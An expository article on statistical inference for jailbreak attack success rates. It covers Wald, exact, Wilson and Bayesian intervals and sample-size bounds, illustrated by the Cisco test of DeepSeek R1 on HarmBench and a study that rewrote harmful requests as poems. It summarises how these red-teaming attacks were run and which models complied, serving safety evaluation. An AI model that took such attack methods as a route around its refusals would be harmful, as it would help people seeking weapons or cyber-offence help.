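# Statistical inference for attack success rates of 0% and 100% from small prompt sets

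## What an attack success rate measures

Developers of large language models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer. Safety researchers test how well these refusals hold by attacking the models, a practice called red teaming. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply. Researchers usually summarize a round of attacks with the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of tested harmful requests for which an attack succeeded.

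Many tests use only a few dozen requests, and the attack success rate sometimes comes out at exactly 0% or 100%, a *boundary result*. Ordinary statistical tools need the most care with these results, even though they look like the clearest findings a test could produce. The main examples here are two published tests with boundary results, one on 50 requests and one on 20.

### The Cisco test and the poetry study

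The first test comes from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, which published it on 31 January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its main target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. The requests came from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection for comparing attacks and defences. It includes 400 harmful behaviours in text form, sorted into seven categories, from cybercrime to harassment.

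The team drew 50 of the 400 behaviours uniformly at random and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to 0. At that setting, a model's answers are nearly repeatable. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The algorithm jailbroke DeepSeek R1 on all 50 behaviours, an ASR of 100%. The assessment cost less than $50.

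The team ran the same test on five other models. OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest rate, 26% (13 of 50 requests), and the rest fell between 36% and 96%, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a rate of 96% (48 of 50), according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*.

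The second test dates from November 2025. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each putting a harmful request into verse. They counted eight poems on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six on cyber offence, three on manipulation, and three on the loss of human control over AI. (Their results table, which lists every poem, has seven on weapons and four on loss of control.) They sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine developers, with the developers' default safety settings.

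Three open-weight language models, all among the 25 models tested, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the majority label stood. Human reviewers decided the uncertain cases and checked the panel against human labels on 600 responses from the study as a whole. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded unsafely to all 20 poems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to none. Across all 25 models, 310 of 500 responses were unsafe, a rate of 62%, though those 500 responses were to the same 20 poems.

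### Requests, attempts and judges

A *request* is one harmful goal from a prompt set, such as a HarmBench behaviour or what one poem asks for. An *attempt* is one model response to that request, and a tester may make many. The *judge* decides whether a response counts as a success. It can be a person, a trained classifier, another language model, or a simple program that looks for refusal phrases.

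Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because in practice the figure is the share of requests counted as successes, not the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests and succeeds exactly once with each. Only 50 of the 500 attempts (10%) succeed, but the ASR is 100% if one success is enough to count a request.

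In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to the small model Llama 2-7B, with unchanged wording and no jailbreak, and collected 100 answers to each. Under one judge, a program that passes any answer free of listed refusal phrases, the ASR was 100%. A request counted as a success if at least one of its answers passed, so as few as 50 of the 5,000 answers could have produced this rate. Under a stricter judge, a language model that also scored how specific and convincing an answer was, the ASR for the same experiment was 50%.

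Some papers count differently. HarmBench formally defines ASR for one behaviour at a time, as the share of test prompts that elicited it. Bisconti and colleagues divide unsafe responses by all responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one response per poem, so counting responses gives the same rate as counting requests. The choice may matter a good deal for DeepSeek R1. Cisco defines its ASR as "the percentage of behaviors for which jailbreaks were found", and a search algorithm can fail with several prompts before it finds one that works. The 100% therefore does not mean that R1 complied with every prompt the algorithm tried.

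### The quantity behind the percentage

Both tests targeted DeepSeek R1, and the two publications together contain four attack success rates for a model of that name. Besides the 20 poems, Bisconti and colleagues used 1,200 harmful prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, first in plain prose and then converted to verse by a language model.

| Requests | How the testers put them to DeepSeek R1 | Judge | ASR |
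|---|---|---|---|
| 50 drawn at random from HarmBench (Cisco) | Automatic jailbreaking algorithm | Refusal detection software, human checks | 100% |
| 20 hand-written poems (Bisconti and colleagues) | Once each | Panel of three models, human checks | 85% |
| 1,200 MLCommons prompts in machine-written verse | Once each | The same panel | 68% |
| 1,200 MLCommons prompts in prose | Once each | The same panel | 13% |

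It would be a mistake to ask which of the four is R1's true attack success rate. Each one answers a different question. Chouldechova and colleagues make this precise with a distinction from inferential statistics. The number that a study produces is an estimate. The *estimand* is the quantity in the wider population that the estimate stands in for, and for an ASR three things fix it:

- a success criterion *s*, which states exactly what kind of response counts as undesirable;
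- a distribution *D* of harmful requests, meaning the population of requests that matter and how much weight each has;
- the conditions *C*, which cover the attack method, the attacker's resources and information, and the other constraints on the attack.

With one attempt per request, the estimand is the probability that a request picked at random from *D* and put to the model under *C* yields a response that meets *s*. With more attempts, the tester must also specify a rule for combining the results into a verdict on the request, and a different rule gives a different estimand. The conditions are easy to overlook. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough (2026)* argues that a rate from one setting of an attack cannot characterise the threat, because success varies substantially with factors such as the attack's prompt template and the number of conversation rounds.

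The tester rarely has direct access to the ideal criterion *s* and instead uses a judge, which approximates *s* with some errors. The 50 or 20 requests on hand likewise approximate *D*. The criterion *s* can itself be a poor definition of an undesirable response. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a response counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Even if a judge applied that definition without error, the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

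Two rates support a conclusion about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. The paper calls the first condition conceptual coherence and illustrates it with a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that wouldn't show the new drug is better, however many patients took part. Likewise, R1's rates of 100% in January 2025 and 85% in November don't show that it became safer, because the requests, the attack and the judge had all changed.

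The first condition is much closer to being met within the Cisco test. All six models faced an attack algorithm on requests from the same benchmark, so the estimands at least look alike. The second condition can still fail, for instance if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

The framework requires testers to specify the distribution of harmful requests they care about, which few could do. Cisco drew its prompts at random, so its population is clearly the 400 text behaviours of HarmBench, weighted equally. The 20 poems have no such population, because their authors wrote them rather than drawing them from a larger set of poems by a method that a statistician could model.

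### Three claims from 50 successes in 50

Chouldechova and colleagues also separate three kinds of claim that people base on these numbers. A *descriptive* claim summarises what happened in the test, such as "The algorithm found a jailbreak for each of the 50 requests." It is true if the records and the judge are right, and statistical analysis can't strengthen or weaken it.

An *inferential* claim goes beyond the cases in the test. "The algorithm would find a jailbreak for nearly all of HarmBench" is inferential, and Cisco's random draw of 50 behaviours supports it, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. It is easy to make an inferential claim when describing only the tested cases. Cisco's post explains the 100% by stating that there was "not a single prompt from the HarmBench set" without an affirmative answer from R1, although the team had tried only one in eight of the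 set's behaviours. A claim about the harmful requests people might actually send is also inferential, and the draw supports it only if HarmBench resembles those requests.

An *evaluative* claim adds a judgement of worth, such as safe, unsafe or better. Cisco's conclusion that R1 "lacks robust guardrails" is an example. Such a claim needs both the inference and an argument that the estimand captures what people mean by safety. That argument is open to dispute even for a careful benchmark. Under the criterion of Mazeika and colleagues, a response counts as a success if the model clearly tried to carry out the behaviour, so computer code that does not run can still count. They chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its skill, which is sensible for a test of refusals. A high rate therefore shows willingness but does not measure how much harm the answers could do.

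One claim in Cisco's post, that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", is about causes and fits none of the three kinds. The test compared finished models that differ in many ways, not versions of R1 trained with and without those methods. Its 50 successes in 50 attempts are therefore no evidence about the effect of the training methods, and a larger sample would not fix this.

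### P-values, confidence intervals and coverage

Inferential claims need to allow for chance in sampling, and the standard tools for this are easiest to see on a rate other than 0% or 100%. Take the algorithm's 13 successes in 50 attempts against o1-preview. Suppose the algorithm would succeed against this model on half of all requests. The test is then like 50 tosses of a fair coin, and 13 heads or fewer come up about once in 2,100 such tests, so the *p-value* of that supposition is about 0.0005. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued on behalf of the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. If the supposed rate is 35% instead of 50%, the p-value of the same 13 successes is about 0.12, and the result is unremarkable.

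The p-value measures how unusual the data would be if the supposition were true, not the probability that the supposition is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the calculation also assumes everything else in the model is true. A tiny p-value may therefore mean that the supposed rate is wrong, that the requests were not a random sample, or that someone selected the result for its size.

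A *confidence interval* is found by repeating this calculation for every possible true rate and keeping the rates that give a p-value above a cut-off, usually 0.05. For 13 successes in 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to about 40%. (It would be slightly narrower if it accounted for the 50 requests being an eighth of HarmBench's text behaviours.) Several formulas for the interval exist, and the differences between them matter most at observed rates of 0% and 100%.

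The 95% is the method's *coverage*, the share of its intervals that contain the true value over many repeated studies. Suppose the true rate is 30% and many teams each draw their own 50 requests. A team with 15 successes gets an interval of about 18% to 45%, which contains 30%. A team with 8 successes gets about 7% to 29%, which does not. If the method has 95% coverage, then in the long run 95% of the teams get an interval that contains 30%. No team can tell whether its own interval does, so Greenland and colleagues reject the common reading that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

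That reading is hard to unlearn. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and methodology teachers. It reports misreadings of p-values and confidence intervals in every group.

Systematic errors may be a greater problem for attack success rates than sampling error. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which requests the tester drew, but not for a judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones or a prompt set unlike anything people would send. Chouldechova and colleagues say that systematic errors of this sort are their main concern, and using more requests will not remove them.

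### When one success is enough

Showing that R1 can give harmful answers requires no statistical inference, because one truly harmful answer is enough, however many requests were in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof" and exclude it from their criticism. It is meant to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for, which may be all a developer needs to find and repair weaknesses. The judge still has to be right about the one response, but a person can check that by reading it. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a single success doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes.

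Sampling error also disappears when the test covers the whole population of interest. A team that ran Cisco's algorithm on all 400 HarmBench behaviours could report the attack success rate for HarmBench without an interval to account for the choice of requests.

One success shows that an attack can work, but a rate of 0%, even over 20,000 prompts, does not show that no attack can. GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe response to the 20 hand-written poems, but when Bisconti and colleagues sent it the 1,200 MLCommons prompts in machine-written verse, the panel labelled 1.47% of its responses unsafe, or roughly 18.

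## Confidence intervals when no attack or every attack succeeds

GPT-5 nano's results on the two sets of poems could both come from the same true attack success rate. A model with a true rate of 1.47% would give no unsafe responses to 20 random requests about 74% of the time (0.9853^20 ≈ 0.74). A score of 0 out of 20 fits many true rates besides zero. A confidence interval should show which ones, but the formula most people learn first can't do this when the observed rate is 0% or 100%.

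Every interval in this section assumes that the requests are independent random draws from the population of interest. The 20 poems were not drawn this way, so the intervals for 20 requests show only the uncertainty that would remain with a random sample of that size.

### Why the usual interval shrinks to zero width

The textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one. For n requests and a true rate p, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Testers don't know p, so they use the observed rate instead. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. By the central limit theorem, observed rates follow this curve closely when n is large. For the 13 successes in 50 against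 o1-preview, the standard error is 6.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 13.8% to 38.2%, close to the 15% to 40% given earlier.

All 50 attacks on DeepSeek R1 succeeded, so the observed rate p is 1 and the term 1 − p is 0. The standard error is therefore 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this would mean that the algorithm never fails against R1, which 50 requests cannot prove. The standard error is also 0 when no attack succeeds, because p is then 0. In both cases, the formula estimates the variation in a population from a sample that happens to have none.

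When the observed success rate is near but not at 0% or 100%, the Wald interval can extend beyond the possible range. For example, Llama 3.1 405B's 48 successes in 50 requests give an interval of 90.6% to 101.4%. With 50 requests, this happens whenever there are one to three successes or one to three failures.

The simple bootstrap also produces zero-width intervals in these cases. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the results and measuring how much the rate varies among them. Every sample drawn from 50 successes contains 50 successes, so the rate never varies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem.) They list Meta's report on its Llama 3 models among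 several recent works on language models that recommend or use the Wald formula.

A zero-width interval usually misses the true rate. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 50 requests has no successes about 60% of the time, and the interval is then 0% to 0%. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 40% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) point out in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that for any fixed sample size, this coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0% or 100%.

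They also show that a larger sample does not always improve coverage. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 requests and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of the total. The upper limit of their intervals is about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% when n reaches 592, so all of these intervals then miss the true rate.

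### The exact bound and the rule of three

A better bound starts from the probability of the result itself. If each request succeeds with probability p, the probability that none of n requests succeeds is (1 − p)^n. With 20 requests and a true rate of 5%, that is 0.36, so a score of zero would be unremarkable. At 10% it is 0.12, and at 20% only 0.01. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to exactly 0.05:

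(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 20, the bound is 13.9%. Any higher success rate would produce 0 successes in 20 attempts less than 5% of the time.

The bound is easy to approximate mentally. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, gives 15% for 20 requests, where the exact figure is 13.9%, and 6% for 50, where the exact figure is 5.8%. It always overestimates the bound, but the error is negligible by 300 requests.

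The same question arises in drug trials. A drug may cause serious reactions even if no patient in a trial has one. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this point in their 1983 paper in the medical journal JAMA, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and recommended the rule of three to doctors. If none of 1,500 patients has a reaction, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 500 for the true rate. If none of 20 does, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 7.

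The same reasoning applies to a rate of 100% if one counts failures instead of successes. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in 50 attempts is p^50, which equals 0.05 when p is 94.2%. The one-sided 95% lower bound for R1 is therefore 94.2%.

### One-sided or two-sided

The bound of 13.9% puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% for a true rate above the interval and 2.5% for one below it. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 16.8% for 0 successes in 20 requests. For 50 successes in 50 requests, the two-sided lower limit is 92.9%.

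A tester who normally reports two-sided 95% intervals but switches to the one-sided bound after a score of zero can get less than 95% coverage. After a score of zero, the 2.5% error allowance for the lower side goes unused because no true rate lies below 0%. But the tester did not know beforehand that the score would be zero, and after a higher score the interval can lie entirely above the true rate. If the true rate is 14%, for example, 20 requests produce no successes 4.9% of the time, and the one-sided upper bound of 13.9% is then too low. Another 1.5% of the time, they produce seven or more successes, and the two-sided interval lies entirely above 14%. Coverage is therefore 93.6%.

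Evaluators should therefore choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before the test, based on the question they need to answer. A developer who only needs to know whether a rate is below some limit can use the one-sided bound of 13.9%. A table that gives intervals for many models, some at 0% and some at 60%, should use two-sided intervals throughout.

The interval for Cisco's test can be slightly narrower because Cisco drew its 50 prompts from only 400 HarmBench text behaviours. If 26 of the 400 resisted the algorithm, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 2.8% of the time. With 27, the chance drops to 2.4%, below the 2.5% cutoff for a two-sided 95% interval. The lower limit for R1 is therefore 374 of 400, or 93.5%, compared with 92.9% without accounting for the size of the population.

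### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The two-sided exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. It is called exact because it uses the true probabilities of the counts rather than a bell-curve approximation. In general, the upper limit is the success rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have that probability.

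Edwin Wilson had published a different method in 1927. It still uses the bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate, so the interval no longer collapses. The interval includes every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. After no successes the observed rate is 0, so the upper limit is the p that equals 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Squaring both sides and solving gives 3.84/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared.

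Bayesian methods begin with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate is before the test. Updating the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, which describes how plausible each rate is after the test. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, a property that people wrongly attribute to confidence intervals.

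Two priors are common for rates. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, which many statisticians use as a neutral default, puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Both are beta distributions, which makes the posterior easy to calculate. After s successes in n requests, the posterior is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) under the uniform prior and Beta(s + ½, n − s + ½) under the Jeffreys prior.

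The table gives each method's upper limit when no attack succeeds. Subtracting that limit from 100% gives the method's lower limit when all n attacks succeed.

| Method | Upper limit after 0 of n | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 13.9% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 0.99% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 16.8% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.22% |
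| Wilson, two-sided | 3.84/(n + 3.84) | 16.1% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 1.26% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1)) | 16.1% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 1.22% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 97.5th percentile of Beta(½, n + ½) | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.83% |

The uniform prior has a simple reading here. Its upper limit is the Clopper–Pearson limit for one more request without a success.

Both Bayesian rows use *equal-tailed* intervals, which cut off 2.5% of the posterior at each end. After no successes, the posterior is highest at 0% and falls from there, so cutting off its lowest 2.5% removes the rates that fit the data best. With a uniform prior and a score of 0 of 20, the interval runs from 0.12% to 16.1%. It excludes 0% only because of how it is constructed, since nothing in the data counts against 0%. The same method would exclude 100% after 50 successes in 50 attempts.

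This matters for models that are hard to attack. If the true rate is 0.1%, a score of 0 of 20 is almost certain, and the interval for that score starts just above the true rate. Higher scores move the interval further up, so it never contains the true rate and its coverage is zero. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues set the lower limit of the Jeffreys interval to 0 after no successes, and the upper limit to 1 after n successes in n. Another solution is to keep the 95% of the posterior with the highest density, which gives 0% to 13.3% for 0 of 20 under the uniform prior. The Python code that Bowyer and colleagues give for a single model uses the equal-tailed interval without either correction, so anyone who runs it on a boundary result should replace the limit nearest the boundary by hand.

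### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods by simulation. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 sets in all. They computed intervals by every method at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the whole experiment five times with new random numbers.

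At 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Its coverage was lower with fewer questions, and the bootstrap's coverage was also well below the stated level. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated coverage at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. In a separate simulation with clustered questions, such as several about the same passage, every method that assumed independence had too little coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters kept the right coverage.

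The simulation somewhat favours the uniform prior, because a 95% credible interval has an average coverage of 95% by construction when the true rates come from the analyst's prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates drawn from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior didn't match, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, but less so as the samples grew. None of these checks concentrated on true rates of 1% or 99%, where observed rates of 0% or 100% are most common, so the older statistical literature is a better guide there.

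In *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, Agresti and Coull (1998) calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals directly from the probabilities of the counts and averaged it over all true rates.

| Requests | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
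| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Their Wald figure for 100 requests nearly matches the simulation's 92.5%, as it should, since both average over the same range of true rates.

### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

No one in this literature defends the Wald interval for small samples. The dispute is between the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose coverage never falls below 95%, and intervals such as Wilson's, whose coverage averages about 95% but is sometimes lower. The question is whether 95% should be the minimum coverage over all possible true rates, as in statistical theory, or the average. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use intervals think of average coverage, and that by this standard the Clopper–Pearson interval is needlessly wide. With 50 requests, Wilson's coverage is closer to 95% than Clopper–Pearson's for 96% of the possible true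 rates.

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they recommend Agresti and Coull's simplified form of the Wilson interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula.

Several statisticians who commented on that paper disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage as equally bad as too little, and they measured how much guaranteeing at least 95% coverage adds to an interval's width. Some newer exact intervals are narrower than Clopper–Pearson, and their coverage still never falls below 95%. With 25 requests, these intervals were on average shorter than Wilson's when the true rate was below 10% or above 90%. The Jeffreys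 interval was shorter still, but by 2.5 percentage points at most. Brown and colleagues had acknowledged that better exact methods than Clopper–Pearson exist.

In *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), Thulin observes that exact intervals are still common in applied work, although methodologists often consider them too conservative.

Wilson's method has its lowest coverage when the true attack success rate is close to 0% or 100%, but the interval for zero successes does not cause this. Agresti and Coull trace the problem to the interval for one success or, near 100%, one failure. With 50 requests and one success, Wilson's interval starts at 0.354%. If the true rate is just below that, only a test with zero successes gives an interval that contains it, so coverage is about 84%, the probability of that result. Coverage this low persists however large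 the sample, although the true rate at which it occurs moves closer to zero.

The Jeffreys interval can be too short when no attack succeeds. If the true rate is 12%, a test of 20 requests has no successes about 8% of the time, and the interval then ends at 11.7%, just below the true rate. Brown and colleagues noticed such misses and proposed a modified version. After no successes, it replaces the Jeffreys upper limit with 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the limit from the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which they otherwise criticize. For 0 of 20, this limit is 16.8%.

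The dispute therefore matters little when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. The Clopper–Pearson and Wilson limits differ by less than a percentage point at 20 requests, and from 46 requests upward the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower. For a single rate of 0% or 100%, Clopper–Pearson guarantees coverage with almost no added width. Wilson is a sensible choice for a table of mostly intermediate rates, provided it is used for every rate in the table.

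The *mid-P* interval is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed result. Agresti and Coull, in their comment on the 2001 paper, described it as close to a gold standard in practice. After no successes, its upper limit p satisfies ½(1 − p)^n = 0.025, or (1 − p)^n = 0.05. A two-sided mid-P interval for 0 of 20 therefore ends at 13.9%. The one-sided exact bound is also 13.9%, which can confuse readers who compare figures.

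Some jailbreak researchers already report suitable intervals. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) reports no successes in 500 multi-turn attempts, each on a different scenario, to get offensive content from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a Wilson interval of 0.0% to 0.8%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) uses Wilson's method because several of its rates were near 0% or 100%. In its test without any added defence, four of six open-weight models refused all 100 jailbreak prompts. Wilson's formula gives each of the four an interval of 0% to 3.7%, so their true attack success rates could still differ.

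### How much the prior matters after zero successes

The choice between the usual neutral priors makes little difference to a middling result once there are a few dozen requests, but it can nearly double the upper limit when no attack succeeds, as the table of upper limits shows. For 0 of 20, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper limit of 11.7%, the uniform prior 16.1%, and a Beta(2, 2) prior 21.9%. The Beta(2, 2) prior is highest at 50% and underlies the advice to add two successes and two failures.

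More requests shrink all three limits but leave the ratios between them almost unchanged. In a large sample without a success, each limit is roughly a constant divided by n, and the constant depends on the prior: about 2.5 for Jeffreys, 3.7 for uniform and 5.6 for Beta(2, 2). At 300 requests the limits are 0.83%, 1.22% and 1.8%, so the highest is still more than twice the lowest. A gap of one percentage point may be harmless, but if someone wants to know whether a rare failure happens once in 100 requests or once in 200, the answer depends partly on the prior.

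A score of 0 of 20 makes a success rate of 20% very unlikely, but it barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, since either rate would almost always produce that score. Among rates this low, the posterior therefore keeps nearly the same shape as the prior. No test can establish a rate of exactly zero under these priors either, because they spread probability smoothly over all rates and give none to any single value. An analyst could instead reserve some prior probability for a rate of exactly zero, but the result would then depend heavily on how much was reserved.

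Informative priors can narrow the interval further. If the previous version of a model also scored 0 of 20, and the tester uses the posterior from that test as the prior for the new version, the upper limit falls from 16.1% to 8.6%, the same as for 0 of 40 in a single test. This is reasonable if the two versions behave alike, but the new version may have lost some of its safety training, and testers are often checking for exactly that. Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad, uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars.

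A Bayesian interval for a score of 0% or 100% should be reported with its prior, and preferably with the limit under a second prior. The exact bound needs no prior because it only identifies which true rates would make the observed score unusual, without considering how plausible those rates were beforehand.

### How many requests a bound requires

The exact formula also gives the number of requests, n, needed to bound the success rate below a chosen value b. If no attack succeeds, one-sided 95% confidence requires (1 − b)^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05/ln(1 − b). For b = 1%, this gives 298.07, so a tester needs 299 requests without a success. The two-sided method needs 368.

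The calculation assumes that no attack succeeds. To allow for one success, the tester must instead find the n at which the probability of at most one success, (1 − b)^n + n × b × (1 − b)^(n − 1), falls to 0.05.

| To show that the rate is below | Requests needed with no success | Requests needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

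Both main examples use far fewer requests than the lower rows of the table. The lowest possible upper bound is 13.9% with 20 requests and 5.8% with 50. Even if an attack failed on every request in a 50-request test like Cisco's, that would not be enough to show that its success rate is below 5%.

The same numbers apply to claims about very high rates. To show that an attack works on more than 99% of requests, a tester needs 299 successes in a row, while Cisco had 50. Pratap and colleagues use the two-sided exact bound to find that six successes in six attempts are enough to show a true rate above one half. The lower limit is 47.8% for five successes in five attempts and 54.1% for six in six.

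A single success widens the interval considerably. If one of the 299 requests succeeds, the one-sided upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. In a test of 50, one success raises the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval from 7.1% to 10.6%, although the observed rate rises only from 0% to 2%. Similarly, a single refusal in Cisco's test of R1 would have reduced the lower limit from 92.9% to 89.4%. One judge's decision on one response can therefore shift the limit by about 3.5 percentage points in a test of this size.

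One success in 50 attempts also raises the lower end of the interval from 0% to 0.05%.

Testers must also fix the number of requests in advance, because each row of the table assumes a test of fixed length. Suppose a team plans 299 requests, sees one success, and decides to continue to 473, hoping to see no more. The team has given itself two chances to pass. If the true rate is exactly 1%, it has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 requests, and a 2.6% chance of seeing exactly one success in the first 299 and none in the next 174. Its total risk of wrongly declaring the rate to be below 1% is therefore 7.6%, rather than the 5% it would report.

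## Which harmful requests a small prompt set represents

The exact lower bound of 94.2% for DeepSeek R1 refers to a population of requests, but nothing in the formula identifies that population.

The 50 successes in 50 requests can support claims about three sets of requests. The first is the 50 tested behaviours, where the rate is 100% and there is nothing left to estimate. The second is HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, 350 of which the team never tried. The third and widest is every harmful request people might make of the model, in any wording. Readers of a safety test usually care about this third set, and a benchmark is useful to them only as a stand-in for it.

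Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for tests of ability in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST, the US standards institute that published their report, explains that *benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in a benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is performance across the broader set of similar questions. The two estimates can be nearly the same but need different intervals. Once a model has answered every question in the benchmark, the only uncertainty in its benchmark accuracy comes from randomness in its answers. An interval for generalized accuracy must also account for the choice of questions, so it is wider. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

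### The 350 untested behaviours

Suppose R1 would have resisted the jailbreaking algorithm on K of HarmBench's 400 behaviours. The test found no resistance, so all K must be among the 350 behaviours that the team did not draw. The first of them lands there with probability 350/400, the next with probability 349/399, and so on. The chance that all of them do is

(350/400) × (349/399) × … × ((351 − K)/(401 − K)).

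For K = 21 this is 5.6%, and for K = 22 it is 4.9%. At one-sided 95% confidence, R1 could therefore have resisted on as many as 21 of the 400 behaviours, and the attack success rate for the whole benchmark is at least 379 of 400, or 94.75%. (The two-sided version, given earlier, allows 26.)

This bound tightens faster than the ordinary one as the sample grows, because fewer behaviours remain untested. After 100 successes in 100, the attack could have failed on at most 10 of the 400 behaviours. After 200 in 200, that limit falls to four, and after all 400 it is zero. Cisco spent less than $50 on the assessment, so the full benchmark would have cost less than $400 at the same price per behaviour.

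According to Cisco's post, the 50 prompts covered six categories of harm, but HarmBench has seven. A random draw of 50 prompts would miss a category of average size, about 57 behaviours, only about once in 4,000 draws. The team may have left a category out before drawing, or the missing category may be a small one. If the team left one out, the bound applies only to the other six.

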